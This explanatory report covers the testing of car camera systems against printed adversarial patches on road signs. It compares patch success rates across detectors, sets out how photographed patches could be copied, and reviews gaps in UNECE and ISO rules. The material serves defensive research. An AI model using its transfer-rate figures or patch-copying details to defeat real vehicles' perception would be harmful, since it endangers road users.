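Ethics review mostly concerns the people who take part in a study. *BadPatch* (Wang and colleagues, Fudan University) had ethics approval for the 20 participants who helped with its T-shirt photographs. A test with a patched sign in an empty car park involves no participant except the driver, but the sign could endanger others if nobody takes it down afterwards.

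### Why recordings of ordinary driving don't help

Companies that record ordinary traffic can search their recordings for rare weather, but adversarial patches may be too rare to collect this way. About a fifth of the labelled nuScenes frames show rain, so a random sample of about 5,000 would contain 1,000 rainy ones. If one sign in ten million carried an adversarial patch, finding 1,000 of them would take about ten billion sightings of signs.

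Even one in ten million may be far too high. There seems to be no publicly documented case of anyone outside research using a computed patch against a car on a public road. Many real signs have graffiti and ordinary stickers, which are worth testing, but nobody computed them to defeat a model.

A successful attack would also be hard to find in the recordings. A patch that hides a sign leaves no detection to search for. Engineers would have to compare each recording with a map or with earlier drives to find signs that the system had missed, and most of those would be blocked by a lorry or a branch.

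However, the lack of known attacks is only weak evidence that they will stay rare. Rain is about as common from one year to the next, but if someone published a pattern that worked on a popular car, copies could appear on many signs within weeks.

### How printed patches go out of date

APRICOT's patches can test newer detectors only as transfer attacks, and *BadPatch* shows roughly how much weaker such attacks can be. Wang and colleagues computed patches to hide people from 11 detectors, then tested these patches and others from earlier papers on all 11. The tests were digital, so printing did not affect the results. The table gives the attack success rates against YOLOv12s, a detector from 2025.

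| Pattern | Success against YOLOv12s |
|---|---|
| Computed for YOLOv12s | 63.7% |
| Computed for YOLOv5s | 25.7% |
| Computed for YOLOv3 | 26.8% |
| T-SEA, computed for YOLOv4-tiny | 62.1% |
| Random noise | 12.7% |

The YOLOv5s patch succeeded 69.9% of the time against YOLOv5s but 25.7% against the newer YOLOv12s. YOLOv12s is almost as vulnerable as YOLOv5s when the patch is newly computed, so a team that kept using the printed YOLOv5s patch might wrongly conclude that YOLOv12s was much more robust.

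T-SEA is a method for computing patches that transfer to other detectors, and its patches worked almost as well here as a new patch. Against RT-DETR, a detector of a different design, they succeeded only 32.1% of the time, compared with 56.3% for a patch computed for RT-DETR. Such patches could keep a printed collection useful for longer, though how much longer would depend on the detector.

APRICOT's photographs show the same problem, though less clearly. Printed patches computed for Faster R-CNN produced the intended false object 17% of the time on that detector, 5% on RetinaNet and never on SSD. But patches computed for SSD succeeded more often on Faster R-CNN (14%) than on SSD (6%). All these rates are low, so the comparison is based on few successes.

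Keeping a collection of printed patches current costs more with every new model. A leaderboard with 20 models, ten new patches for each and 300 photographs per patch would need 60,000 photographs. Defences would add to that total, since each one needs its own adaptive attack. More funding would allow more frequent updates, but the photographs would always show attacks on earlier models.

Differences in printing and photography add to the problem. Hingun's group notes that results can't be compared directly because researchers have printed their patches on different printers and photographed them at different angles and distances and in different light. Chi and colleagues report that colour loss in printing and badly placed patches also affect an attack's success. Braunegg's group kept the APRICOT patches consistent by printing them all on the same model of printer and the same kind of matte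 card, but a laboratory with a different printer could not be sure of reproducing them.

### Closed systems and the release of patches

Carmakers are in the best position to build a good test set, because they have the networks, the cameras and the cars. Wang's group found evidence that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023 offered camera-based sign recognition. The researchers know of no general way to reverse-engineer these closed systems. A carmaker that published its own failures would give information to attackers and competitors, with little obvious benefit to itself.

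Outside researchers also withhold results. Wang and colleagues did not name the cars they tested, so nobody else can check whether a later software update fixed the stop-sign fault they found.

Releasing a photographed test set could also let others copy its patches, because a sharp photograph of a patch is nearly as good as the original file. A typical APRICOT photograph has 12 million pixels, and the patch fills about 2% of it, or 240,000 pixels. That is equivalent to a square of about 490 by 490 pixels, while the original files were 256 or 600 pixels square. Someone could crop the patch, straighten it and print it again, although the colours would be slightly off. Keeping the original files secret would therefore offer little protection once the photographs were published.

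How much the release would help an attacker depends on the target. Most patches computed for old public detectors would probably fail on a production car, but a large collection would give an attacker more of them to try. Withholding the code is only a partial safeguard, since Wang's group rebuilt three attacks without it, although that took expertise that putting up a ready-made print does not require.

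### What the regulations and standards require

Regulation could require carmakers to run such tests, but the current rules do not. In countries that apply *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), a carmaker needs cybersecurity approval for each type of vehicle. Before approval, the carmaker must assess the risks, protect the vehicle against them and carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" of the protection. The regulation doesn't define a test of camera perception, name a test set or limit the rate of missed signs.

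Two entries in its annex of threats come closest. The first is interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors", for which the listed countermeasures are security controls for systems with remote access. The second is manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as using a magnet to disturb a sensor on the gearbox, for which the listed countermeasures are measures against unauthorised access. Neither set of countermeasures would stop an attack that uses a sticker on a road sign, because the attacker never touches the car or connects to it.

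Carmakers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so an authority could decide that adversarial patches belong in the assessment. That alone would not lead to an independent test, because authorities test a sample of the protections that the maker has documented, concentrating on high risks. If the maker has documented no protection against patches, the authority has none to test.

The results would not become public either. The maker describes its tests and their outcome to the authority, which must keep any trade secrets confidential. At least once a year, the maker also reports what it has learned from monitoring its vehicles, including new cyberattacks. If someone started putting patches on signs, these reports might contain the first evidence, but UNECE does not require anyone to publish them.

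ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design or performance is inadequate, for example when a camera system misjudges a scene. Its scope includes foreseeable misuse but excludes "cybersecurity threats". A patched sign doesn't fit neatly under either this standard or the cybersecurity rules. It exploits a weakness in perception, which is the subject of ISO 21448, but someone put the patch there on purpose, which makes it look like a matter for the cybersecurity rules. Those rules mainly concern electronics, software and communications.

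In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles (ISO, 2024). Its stated scope is unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI components. Wrong outputs caused by a patch could arguably count, but the scope mentions neither attacks nor a test set. The specification was never likely to set a common test. According to the introduction to an August 2024 draft, AI applications vary too much and change too quickly for detailed requirements (ISO, 2024). Each project has to build its own argument that its system is safe, so carmakers could choose whether to include tests with printed patches.

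Both ISO documents are due for revision, so their committees could close the gap. UNECE's regulation also has a mechanism for agreeing on common test criteria. Approval authorities must tell one another what minimum performance they require, and if they can't settle a disagreement, a UNECE working party decides on a common interpretation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, that working party was considering other changes in May 2026, including one on ordinary equipment that connects to a vehicle only for power and another on converted vehicles.

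### Possible remedies

A shared test track would make physical tests safer and easier to compare. Several laboratories could use the same signposts, measured distances and light meters, drive at realistic speeds and split the cost. But every picture would come from one place, so researchers would still need to render patches onto photographs of many streets to test a variety of scenes.

A printable patch kit would let laboratories in different places test with the same patches. It could contain the pattern files, exact print sizes, mounting instructions and a colour chart to photograph beside each patch, so that a laboratory could measure how its printer and camera had changed the colours. The kit would also need software for computing new patches, or it would become outdated in the same way as APRICOT. Before anyone relied on it, a few laboratories should print the same patch and photograph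 it under the same conditions. If their success rates differed widely, the kit would not have made results comparable.

Organisers could also keep the test photographs secret, as KITTI and Cityscapes do with their test labels, so that developers could not train a defence on the patches used to test it. APRICOT used different patches and different photographers for its development and test sets, but the dataset is public. The patches in a secret set would target models the organisers already have, so a new model would face only transfer attacks. For a white-box test, the developer would have to hand over the network. A university might agree, but a carmaker would probably refuse unless the organiser was an approval authority, which already handles carmakers' confidential documents.

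Controlled access, in which only vetted researchers receive the patches, makes most sense for patches that work on a particular production car. For patches computed against public detectors, it would make results harder to check and do little to stop an attacker who can compute similar ones. Researchers could publish those patches freely. If a patch defeats a production car, they could report it to the carmaker first and release it after an agreed period, so that others could test whether the repair worked.
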